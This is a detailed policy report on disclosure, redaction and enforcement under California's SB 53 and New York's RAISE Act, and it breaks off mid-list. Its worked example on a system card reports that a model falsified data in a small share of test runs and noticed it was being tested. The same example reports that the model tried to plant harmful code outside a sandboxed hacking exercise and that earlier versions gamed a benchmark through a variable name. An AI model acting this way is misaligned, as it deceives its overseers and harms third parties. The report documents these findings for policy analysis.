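# Public disclosure and confidential reporting under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

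## The two laws and the two routes for safety information

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws that require developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence models to disclose how they manage the risk of very large-scale disasters. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. The RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. A developer's main duties are to write down its safety procedures, follow them, and report truthfully on the risks it finds. Neither law requires a state official to approve a model before its release.

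Developers publish some safety documents on their own websites and send others in confidence to a state office. In California, that office is the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters. In New York, it is a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which otherwise supervises banks and insurers. Both laws exempt the confidential reports from release under public-records requests.

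### Why collect the information, and why publish only part of it

Much of the reasoning behind SB 53 comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested from three academic and policy leaders. Its starting point is that developers know a great deal about their models that outsiders cannot see. The report cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed. On average, they scored 47% for disclosing risks, 31% for disclosing measures against those risks, and 15% for disclosing the models' effects once in use.

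Governments need the undisclosed information to understand the AI systems they buy, to learn what companies already do before drafting rules, and to decide where to send their few investigators. Bommasani and colleagues also cite older industries to show that companies can keep knowledge of a public risk private for a long time. Oil companies did not fully share their research on climate change with policymakers, and tobacco companies suppressed independent research on their products. The paper does not attribute the same motives to AI companies.

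From this they derive a principle of "trust but verify", which means that officials should use developers' expertise about their own technology while making sure that somebody else can check the claims. They think disclosure alone does not achieve this, so they also recommend independent evaluation and protection for whistleblowers. They lean towards giving the information to the public, since citizens, journalists and academics often spot technological harms before a government agency does.

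They also accept limits on public disclosure. A developer can describe the general risks of its models without helping an attacker, but the details of a specific vulnerability should first go to whoever can fix it. Information that competitors already have can be published with little commercial harm, while more sensitive business information can go to the government if the government keeps it secure. Companies may also not file incident reports. Even mandatory systems, such as the one for adverse reactions to vaccines, show signs of low compliance. Some systems, including NASA's for aviation safety, therefore offer confidentiality as an incentive to report.

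California's lawmakers relied on a narrower justification. The state constitution requires the legislature to explain any new limit on public access to official records, and the final section of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) says that the confidential reports "may contain" details whose release could endanger people or hamper officials who are dealing with an incident. Trade secrets are not part of that finding, although they appear elsewhere in the act. The legislature exempted the reports in full, but "may contain" does not obviously justify withholding a whole report, since officials could in principle release it with the dangerous passages removed.

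### How the two texts came to match

SB 53 was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt. In September 2024 Newsom vetoed Wiener's more demanding bill, SB 1047, and convened the working group that wrote the California Report. The group published a draft in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. The report endorses no particular bill, but about three weeks later Wiener rebuilt a smaller pending bill, SB 53, around its recommendations, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53*, the earlier approach included annual audits by independent assessors, a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and penalties tied to the cost of computing. SB 53 has no audit requirement and a 15-day deadline. The "verify" half of the principle is therefore the weaker half of the statute, because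 a large developer must describe how it uses outside assessors but does not have to hire any.

Wiener's July version of the bill sent confidential incident reports to the state's Attorney General. The act signed on 29 September 2025 sends them to Cal OES instead, so they no longer go to the office that can sue over them.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a provision that would have barred the release of models posing certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, but only after agreeing with lawmakers to replace much of it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate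 specificity". New York governors often settle such objections through a chapter amendment, a follow-up bill that revises a law they have just signed. Lawmakers introduced this one on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one. Most of the new wording comes from California's SB 53. The definitions of a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident match almost word for word, and so does the legislature's finding that developers' voluntary disclosures are not all "consistent and sufficient". The new article drops the original's ban on risky releases. It differs from SB 53 in its shorter deadline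 for reporting incidents (72 hours), its duty to file ownership information, and its office with broad power to write rules. It also lacks California's protections for employees who report dangers.

### Who must comply

Both laws apply to a "frontier developer", meaning a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. A business that only uses, licenses or builds applications on somebody else's model is not a frontier developer, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out.

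President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, also used the figure of 10^26. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold ten times lower. Bommasani and colleagues regard training compute as a convenient proxy because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but it measures a model's cost rather than what it can do. They also note that the compute needed for a given level of performance has been falling. A fixed threshold may therefore miss models that are as capable as those it was written to catch. SB 53 addresses this by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions to the legislature every year, starting no later than 1 January 2027. The legislature would have to change the law for them to take effect.

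The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A small laboratory inside a large conglomerate is therefore a large frontier developer. An independent company that crosses the computing threshold with revenues of $300 million has fewer duties. It must still report safety incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it need not publish a safety framework or summarize its risk assessments for anyone.

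The RAISE Act adds the condition that a model be developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It exempts the Empire AI research consortium, as well as the state's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The term "catastrophic risk" sets the scope of almost everything a large developer has to write. In both laws it means a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on, or use of, a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

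- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes some risks even when the potential harm is large enough to qualify. It does not cover information the model provides if that information is available in substantially similar form from a source other than this kind of AI model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from the model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

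The phrase "single incident" probably matters more than any of these exclusions. If a model helped thousands of unconnected fraudsters steal $2 billion in total, no single theft would come near the threshold, and a developer could leave the problem out of its framework without breaching either act. It could also leave out biased decisions and harm to individual chatbot users. The two acts generally do not cover such harms, though other laws may.

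### Enforcers and penalties

In each state, only the Attorney General can sue for the main civil penalties, and only a large frontier developer can incur them. The grounds are the same in both states: failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with the company's own published framework. California's penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's office can also penalize a large developer $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, for failing to file its ownership statement or to correct false information in it.

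These sums are small for the companies concerned. One million dollars is 0.2% of the minimum revenue that makes a developer "large". According to the Future of Privacy Forum, California's earlier proposal allowed a penalty of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation, which would be up to $10 million on a $100 million training run. Because the penalties in the two acts apply only to large developers, a smaller frontier developer that conceals a critical safety incident breaks the law in both states but faces no civil penalty under either act.

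Members of the public cannot sue to force a disclosure. Under California's act, only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, and New York's act expressly creates no private right of action. California does allow employees of a frontier developer to sue if the company retaliates against them for a protected report.

### Where each kind of information goes

The table lists the six kinds of information the laws deal with. A "framework" is the document in which a large developer explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. A "transparency report" accompanies the release of a new or substantially modified model. An "internal-use summary" covers any assessment of catastrophic risk from models the developer uses internally.

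| Information | Who supplies it | California: who receives it | California: can the public see it? | New York: who receives it | New York: can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Large frontier developers | Anyone, on the developer's website | Yes, apart from redactions | Anyone, on the developer's website | Yes, apart from redactions |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of risk assessments | Anyone, on the developer's website | Yes, apart from redactions | Anyone, on the developer's website | Yes, apart from redactions |
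| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Cal OES | No | The New York office | No |
| Incident report | All frontier developers; members of the public may also report | Cal OES | No; from 2027 a yearly anonymized summary goes to the legislature and governor | The New York office | No; from 2028 a yearly anonymized summary goes to the governor and legislative leaders |
| Employee report | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | The Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company | No; from 2027 a yearly anonymized summary goes to the legislature and governor | No such clause | Not applicable |
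| Ownership filing | Large frontier developers | No such filing | Not applicable | The New York office | The office publishes a list of filers; the act has no specific records exemption for the filing itself |

Neither law requires a developer to send its framework to the state, so officials read it on the company's website like everyone else. The New York office may consider requiring a copy when it writes its rules.

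### The laws' standing in December 2026

SB 53 appears to stand as originally signed, and the RAISE Act as signed in its March 2026 version. No court is known to have blocked either law. The lawsuit that matters most to them so far concerns another Californian law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, has sued to stop it, arguing that the law violates the Fifth Amendment by forcing the company to give up trade secrets and the First by compelling speech (Sokhansanj, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, 2026). By July 2026 the case was before the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* fear that an appeal ruling could apply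 well beyond training data.

It is uncertain how far these arguments would apply to SB 53. The trade-secret argument is weaker there, since developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish. The compelled-speech argument is a bigger problem for the law. Bommasani and colleagues note that courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule when the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial". A release date plainly meets that description, but a company's account of how it approaches the danger of losing control of its models, which is central to the public route, arguably does not.

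The federal government is the other source of pressure. An executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", and Davis Wright Tremaine judged in spring 2026 that the California and New York acts could be prime targets. The order does not repeal state statutes. States have kept legislating, as Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026) reported in June, and Illinois has since adopted its own frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

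Congress could displace the state laws, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a federal framework that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The preemption would cover laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, and large developers would instead have to disclose catastrophic risks under federal law. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws and would let the federal government stop the release of a model it considers unsafe, a power neither state has. Neither draft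 had become law by early December. After November's midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) still treated a federal standard as possible and expected the patchwork of state laws to continue.

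## What developers must publish

A large frontier developer must publish one framework for all its frontier models and a transparency report for each new model. New York will also require the developer to file a statement about its owners.

### The frontier AI framework

The California Legislature defined a framework as a company's "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risk. It must cover ten topics, and New York's list is the same:

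1. how the developer takes account of national standards, international standards and accepted industry practice;
2. the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk;
3. the safeguards it applies in light of those assessments;
4. how it reviews the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
5. its use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
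6. how and when it updates the framework, and how it decides that a modified model needs a new transparency report;
7. how it protects unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) from theft or tampering;
8. how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
9. the internal governance that ensures staff follow these processes;
10. how it handles catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

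The list sets the topics a company must address, but the company decides how to address them. Neither state requires a specific test or safeguard, or sets a level of danger at which development must stop. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

Developers can be penalized for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to write cautiously. For example, a company risks less by saying that it may consult outside experts than by promising to have an outside laboratory test every model.

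Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and update them "as appropriate", so a review can end with no change. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, and it can follow the new version during that time before the public sees it. No official has to approve the change or accept the justification. Anthropic, which develops Claude, endorsed SB 53 partly because companies could no longer abandon their safety commitments "quietly". That description is fair, since a company can still drop a commitment if it does so publicly.

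On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to outline its plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It kept its older safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a separate, voluntary document. OpenAI also has a compliance framework alongside its older Preparedness Framework. The acts do not settle whether a company breaches its statutory framework when it breaks a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy. The company can argue that it does not. An Attorney General could reply that the voluntary policy also meets the definition of a framework, because it is a set of documented protocols for catastrophic risk.

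### Does New York require more detail?

California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" the ten topics, while the New York State Senate's version requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* nevertheless calls the frameworks required by the two laws "identical", and its summary of New York's requirements omits "in detail".

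The alert is right about the topics but probably too hasty about how much detail each law requires. Courts usually assume that a legislature that copies a statute but changes a phrase intended the change to matter. New York's Attorney General can seek a penalty when a large developer fails to publish "a compliant document", so two vague sentences on a topic might satisfy California's law but not New York's. New York's word "handles" also suggests actual practice, while a company can have an "approach" to something it has barely begun.

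The RAISE Act does not specify how much detail is sufficient, and a court may hesitate to fine a company for missing an unstated standard. The New York office could set a standard in its rules. Until it does, the requirement is likely to matter mainly in negotiation, when an official asks a company for a fuller account. Californians might benefit too, since a company would probably find it easier to publish one framework for both states than to maintain two.

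### The transparency report

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must contain seven basic items:

- the developer's website;
- a way for people to contact the developer;
- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports;
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
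- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

A company would probably put most of this on a product page anyway, and none of it requires an assessment of danger. Large developers must add four summaries:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk they carried out under their framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part;
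- any other steps they took to follow the framework for that model.

A developer can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that leading companies were already publishing with new models. California's law also encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best disclosure practices. New York's law omits that sentence, which makes no legal difference because the sentence imposed no duty.

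Both acts define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except when the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A company can therefore use a new model internally for months, or give outside testers access to it, before it has to publish anything about it.

The word "summaries" gives developers considerable freedom. A company that redacts part of a published document must generally describe what it removed and explain why, but it doesn't have to do this for details it left out of a summary. Suppose a company runs twelve tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the model crosses the danger threshold on one of them. The company could accurately write that "most results fell below our thresholds." Readers would not learn which test was the exception or how far the model exceeded the threshold, and the company would not have to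 explain the omission because it had redacted nothing.

California's legislature found that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". But neither act sets a format, a minimum length or a common list of tests, so different companies' summaries may not be comparable. New York's requirement to write "in detail" applies only to the framework, not to the summaries.

A transparency report describes a model at the time of its release. If the developer later discovers that the model is more dangerous than it thought, neither act expressly requires it to revise the report. The developer must publish another report only when it deploys a new or substantially modified model.

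### False and misleading statements

Both states prohibit all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. The wording covers statements in general, so a statement in an interview or in testimony to a legislature could break the rule, as could one in a system card.

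This ban is the main legal limit on selective summaries, because an accurate sentence can still mislead. In the twelve-test example, if the company considered the failed test the most important one, an Attorney General could argue that "most results fell below our thresholds" misled readers. The word "materially" excludes trivial errors, such as a slightly wrong count of test questions.

The ban does not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If executives sincerely believe that a model is safe but nobody has tested it, their good faith is probably not enough to protect a public assurance of safety. A company that tested carefully and later found a bug in the test would have a much better defense. Without the exception, companies would have a strong incentive to reveal as little as possible, since methods for testing AI models are still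 changing quickly. However, the exception makes investigators establish what the company knew at the time, and the company holds most of that evidence.

Older laws against deception still apply. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI alleges misleading safety statements, and its caption cites unfair-competition and nuisance law.

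### New York's ownership filing

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with the New York office and has paid its share of the cost of administering the act. The statement must give the company's legal and trading names, its main address, its New York offices, three contacts and its significant owners.

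A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or has done so in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only those who own at least 50%. Many publicly traded companies have no such owner, so their filings may not name anyone. However, federal securities rules already require most holders of more than 5% of a publicly traded company to disclose their stakes.

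Companies must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information in the statement changes materially.

The office must publish a list of the large developers that have filed, without their contact details. The list will be useful because neither act otherwise requires a company to announce that it is covered. Outsiders often cannot tell, since companies do not always disclose how much computing they used for training, and private companies need not publish their revenues. Journalists can also use the list to ask a well-known developer why it is missing.

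The full filing may also be open to the public. The RAISE Act's exemptions from the public-records law do not mention ownership statements, so anyone could request one, and the office could refuse only under a general exemption in the public-records law. The instruction to leave contact details off the published list also suggests that legislators thought the office might publish more than names.

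### A worked example: OpenAI's framework and system card

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices meet legal requirements. The Preparedness Framework remained the basis of OpenAI's own approach. The new document is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its safety framework under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

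The table compares its 20 pages with the ten required topics.

| Required topic | What OpenAI discloses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standards | It draws on an international AI management standard (ISO 42001), federal guidance from NIST, and industry practice | Which of its procedures come from which standard |
| 2. Thresholds | Three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control | The test scores that separate the tiers |
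| 3. Safeguards | It matches safeguards to a model's capability and does not deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk | Which safeguards each tier requires, and how much risk is acceptable |
| 4. Review before use | It tests models before deployment and records why it considers the risk acceptable | Who makes the final decision; for more on governance it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework |
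| 5. Third parties | It "may" seek advice or testing from outside experts | When it will do so, and whom it will ask |
| 6. Updates | It reviews the framework every 12 months and publishes material changes within 30 days | What counts as a substantially modified model under SB 53 |
| 7. Security of weights | Encryption, access controls, approval by several people, monitoring and outside audits | The detailed design of these controls |
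| 8. Incidents | It has a response plan, and it outlines how staff detect, investigate and report incidents | The criteria for judging how severe an incident is |
| 9. Governance | It names the responsible legal entities and the board committee that oversees material updates | How staff resolve disagreements about risk |
| 10. Internal use | It applies its risk process to internal use "in some cases", for risks from models that get around oversight | Which cases |

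A reader learns most from the tiers. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches Tier 2 when it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Tier 3 when it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. These definitions are specific enough for an outsider to argue that OpenAI has placed a model in the wrong tier. OpenAI calls its tiers for loss of control "exploratory", except those for AI that improves itself.

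The passage on outside experts is the clearest test of New York's wording. It lists some possible forms of help, such as independent evaluations and stress tests of safeguards, but commits OpenAI to none of them. California's act requires a company to describe how it "approaches" the use of third parties, and "we may consult them" arguably does that. New York requires a detailed description of how OpenAI handles the matter, and it is much harder to read the passage as one. The phrase "in some cases" on internal use has the same weakness. If New York's office or Attorney General wants to show that "in detail" has a practical effect, these are the sort of passages to question.

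OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September with the model's release, corresponds to a transparency report and is much more detailed than a summary. OpenAI reports that Astra reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack capability and the "High" level for biological and chemical risk, but stayed below "High" for the ability to improve AI systems.

These levels come from the voluntary Preparedness Framework, so readers have to translate them into the tiers of OpenAI's statutory framework. This is fairly easy for biology, where "High" closely matches Tier 2 and "Critical" matches Tier 3. Astra's cyber abilities also seem to fit Tier 3, since OpenAI judged that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Still, SB 53 requires summaries of the assessments made under the statutory framework, and readers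 should not have to compare two sets of definitions to work out which tier applies.

For biology, OpenAI explains that it used four tests of laboratory knowledge and set a warning score for each. On 322 virology questions, the warning score was 31%, roughly the level of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 55.78%. On 60 questions about practical know-how, the warning score was 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had often refused to answer because OpenAI trains its models to decline some dangerous questions. When OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. With this cautious method, Astra exceeded three of the four warning scores, and OpenAI treated it as "High". A one-line summary of the results would not have shown how much they depended on the way OpenAI counted refusals.

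The card also reports what outside evaluators found. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, tested a nearly final version for three days. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. Apollo did not regard such low rates as substantial evidence about the model's behavior, because the testing period was short and Astra often remarked in its reasoning that it was being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute placed the model in simulated hacking exercises without telling it whether internet access was allowed. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise, such as trying to slip harmful code into other people's software. An explicit prohibition reduced this to 2 of 500. The acts require a developer to summarize the "extent" of outside involvement, which OpenAI could arguably have done by naming the two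 organizations.

Under the heading of other steps taken, OpenAI describes safeguards for its own use of Astra. It encrypted saved versions of the model, monitored all work in which the model used software tools, required alignment tests before internal use, and restricted that use for an initial period.

Readers learn less about how OpenAI chose its pass marks. In its framework, OpenAI promises to judge models against performance levels set in advance, but it does not publish those levels. In the Astra card, it replaced two older tests for the "Critical" level in biology with three new ones. It had a sensible reason to drop one of the old tests, because some earlier versions of the model had worked out from a variable's name that only one answer in each set was correct. OpenAI set the new pass marks with the help of internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged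 that this was difficult. Astra reached none of these marks. But the public saw the marks and the scores on the same day, so it has to trust OpenAI that the marks were set first.

The decision to release Astra also rested on OpenAI's own judgment. Under the framework, the company can sell even a model in the highest tier if safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level. OpenAI does not define that level in numbers, and neither state requires it to.

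## What developers may black out, and who can check

A developer may remove passages from the frameworks and transparency reports it publishes. The California Legislature and the New York State Senate wrote nearly identical rules for this. A redaction must be "necessary" for one of five purposes:

- to protect the developer's trade secrets;
- to protect the developer's cybersecurity;
- to protect public safety;
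- to protect the national security of the United States;
- to comply with federal or state law.

In the published version, the developer must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". For example, a developer might write that it removed two sentences about staff access to model weights because those details would help an intruder. If even that description would help an intruder, the developer can write less. It must keep the removed text for five years.

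The list of permitted reasons does not include bad publicity or general commercial sensitivity. But the developer decides whether a redaction is necessary, and the rule has no test that weighs the company's interest against the public's. A developer may black out a genuine trade secret even if it is the fact readers most need to judge how dangerous the model is. The main limit in such a case is the ban on misleading statements, which the company could violate if the remaining text gives a false picture of the risk.

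The redaction rule applies only to documents that developers publish. It does not entitle them to black out parts of New York's ownership filing or of the incident reports and internal-use summaries they send to the state. A large developer that redacts too much risks a civil penalty, because the Attorney General could argue that it failed to publish "a compliant document".

### What counts as a trade secret

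Neither act defines a trade secret. A California court would probably use the definition in section 3426.1 of the state's Civil Code, which covers information that has economic value because it is not generally known to the public or to others who could profit from it. The owner must also make reasonable efforts to keep the information secret.

New York has no general trade-secret statute. Its courts rely on a definition from the 1939 Restatement of Torts, legal scholars' summary of case law. Under that definition, a trade secret is information that a business uses and that gives it an advantage over competitors who lack it. Judges consider how widely people know the information, what it cost to develop, and how easily others could duplicate it. The definition generally excludes facts about a single event, such as the amount of a secret bid.

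The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 did define trade secrets. The definition, which appears in AGORA's database of AI laws (*New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, 2025), closely followed federal trade-secret law and excluded anything that competitors could readily find out by proper means. The 2026 amendment removed the definition.

Three sample passages show how the current definitions might work.

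A company would have a weak trade-secret claim if it blacked out the fact that its model answered 56% of the questions on a virology test correctly. Competitors could learn from the score how capable the model is, but not how to build one, and they may be able to run the test themselves once the model is on sale. The company might fear that the score would alarm customers, but that is different from losing an advantage over competitors. The claim is even weaker in New York, where a court could treat a score as the record of a single event. OpenAI published this kind of score for GPT-6 Astra, which makes it harder for another developer to argue that secrecy is necessary. A company would have a better argument if the score revealed how well a secret training method worked.

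A capability threshold is also unlikely to be a trade secret. Competitors gain little from learning how much danger another company will tolerate, and both acts require the framework to cover thresholds. Public safety could justify a narrower redaction. If a threshold listed the laboratory steps that novices find hardest when making a pathogen, the company could black out those steps, which could help an attacker, and publish the threshold in general terms.

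A description of how the company protects its model weights could qualify in part as a trade secret. Encryption and access controls are standard practice, and OpenAI discloses that it uses both. A custom system for detecting theft could be a trade secret in either state, since the company paid to develop it and uses it continuously. But the company would rarely need to claim a trade secret, because the cybersecurity ground covers details that would help a thief, such as which computers hold the weights, and does not require the company to show that the information has commercial value.

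The trade-secret ground is therefore much stronger for information about how a company builds its models than for the results of its safety tests.

### No routine access for the state

Neither act gives officials a routine right to read what a developer has blacked out, and neither sets up a procedure for reviewing redactions. Officials who doubt that a redaction is justified can consult the company's description of it, but the evidence they need may be in the blacked-out passage.

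New York's office could narrow this gap by requiring copies of frameworks. The RAISE Act does not specify whether the office could demand unredacted copies, but the office's power to add reporting requirements is broad enough to support such a rule. A developer could object that the legislature repealed a clause that gave officials this kind of access. The office would also have to plan for public-records requests, because the act's specific exemptions do not mention frameworks.

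Cal OES has no comparable power. SB 53 lets it write regulations only on which federal incident-reporting standards can substitute for California's. Giving it the right to see unredacted frameworks would probably require new legislation.

### What the earlier bills gave officials

The vetoed SB 1047 and the earlier, June 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have let officials see more. Both required a "safety and security protocol", similar to today's framework.

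| | SB 1047 | RAISE Act, June 2025 version | SB 53 and the final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for redactions | "Reasonably necessary" | "Necessary" | "Necessary" |
| Copy sent to the state | Redacted copy to the Attorney General | Redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security and emergency services division | None required |
| Officials' access to a fuller version | Unredacted, if the Attorney General asked | On request, with only the redactions that federal law required | No routine right |
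| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None | None |
| How long the developer keeps the full text | While the model is in use, plus five years | While the model is in use, plus five years | Five years |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer to give the Attorney General "access to the unredacted safety and security protocol upon request". Auditors could also see unredacted material when they needed it for their work. The developer had to publish a redacted version of the audit report and show the Attorney General the full version on request.

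New York's June 2025 text gave officials access to the protocol "with redactions only to the extent required by federal law, upon request". A company could therefore hide a trade secret from the public but generally not from the state. The text, as copied in AGORA, also required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to repeat the tests. SB 1047 had a similar requirement, but neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act has one, so officials who obtained an unredacted framework might still be unable to check the test results behind a release.

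The change in retention periods could matter for models sold for many years. If a company publishes a redacted document in 2026 and still sells the model in 2033, the current acts may have let it discard the redacted text in 2031. Under either earlier bill, it would still have to keep the full protocol.

SB 53 had other checks while it was still a bill. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a version that already contained today's redaction rule. The committee's summary listed no right for officials to see the full text, but the committee proposed adding annual third-party audits from 2030. The July version also required developers to disclose any limits they had placed on outside evaluators, including limits on what the evaluators could tell the public or the government. The committee's September analysis lists removing the audits among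 changes made to address opposition. The final act does not mention limits on what evaluators can disclose.

The access clauses mattered because officials could have used them without first suspecting a violation. An official could have compared the public and full versions of a protocol and asked why a passage was missing. The possibility of such a check would also have discouraged companies from redacting too much.

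Reasonable arguments support dropping the clauses. A state office that collected detailed security plans from every leading AI company would be an attractive target for hackers. Its staff might also lack the expertise to judge whether a passage about model training was commercially valuable. Companies might write less in their protocols if an official who could sue them could read every word. New York's June text also lacked a public-records exemption for protocols that officials obtained. Adopting California's rule gave companies a simpler system.

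The states could have solved most of these problems and kept the right of access. Officials could have read the documents at the company's offices without taking copies, and outside experts could have advised them. SB 1047 exempted protocols held by the Attorney General from public-records requests. The worry that companies would write less is harder to answer, but the penalties for breaking a framework already give them a reason to be cautious. On balance, the states gave up a useful check for a modest gain in security and simplicity.

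### How an attorney general could obtain the full text

Both acts preserve powers that officials have under other laws. California's Government Code lets the heads of state departments, including the Attorney General, subpoena documents when investigating matters within their jurisdiction. New York's Executive Law lets that state's Attorney General issue subpoenas when investigating repeated or persistent fraud or illegality. If a company refused, the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the subpoena.

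After filing a lawsuit, an Attorney General could also request relevant documents through discovery, the process by which each side obtains evidence from the other. If a company objects that the documents contain trade secrets, courts often order disclosure under a protective order, which restricts who may read the documents and how they may use them.

These powers are slower to use than the access clauses in the earlier bills. Investigators need a legal basis for their inquiry, and a dispute over a subpoena can take months. A company may also have lawfully discarded the redacted text before an investigation begins, because it has to keep that text for only five years.

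California's Attorney General could also learn about an improper redaction from an employee. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover safety staff who have reasonable cause to believe that a company has violated the act. An engineer who knew that a company had labeled an embarrassing test result a trade secret could report the redaction, and the company could not use a confidentiality agreement to stop them.

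Even if an Attorney General proved that a redaction was improper, the public might not get to read the passage. Both acts' enforcement clauses provide for civil penalties but do not mention court orders to publish. SB 1047 and the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act expressly allowed an Attorney General to seek injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it. Other laws, such as those against unfair business practices, might still support an order to publish.

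### What an outside reviewer found in Anthropic's redactions

Some outsiders have seen unredacted safety documents at a company's invitation. The most detailed public account comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic gave METR full versions of two reports on "sabotage risk", roughly the risk that a model's own actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

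Anthropic's first report concerned Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers considered four things:

- what kind of information Anthropic had removed, and how much;
- whether they agreed with the reasons it gave;
- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's interest in transparency;
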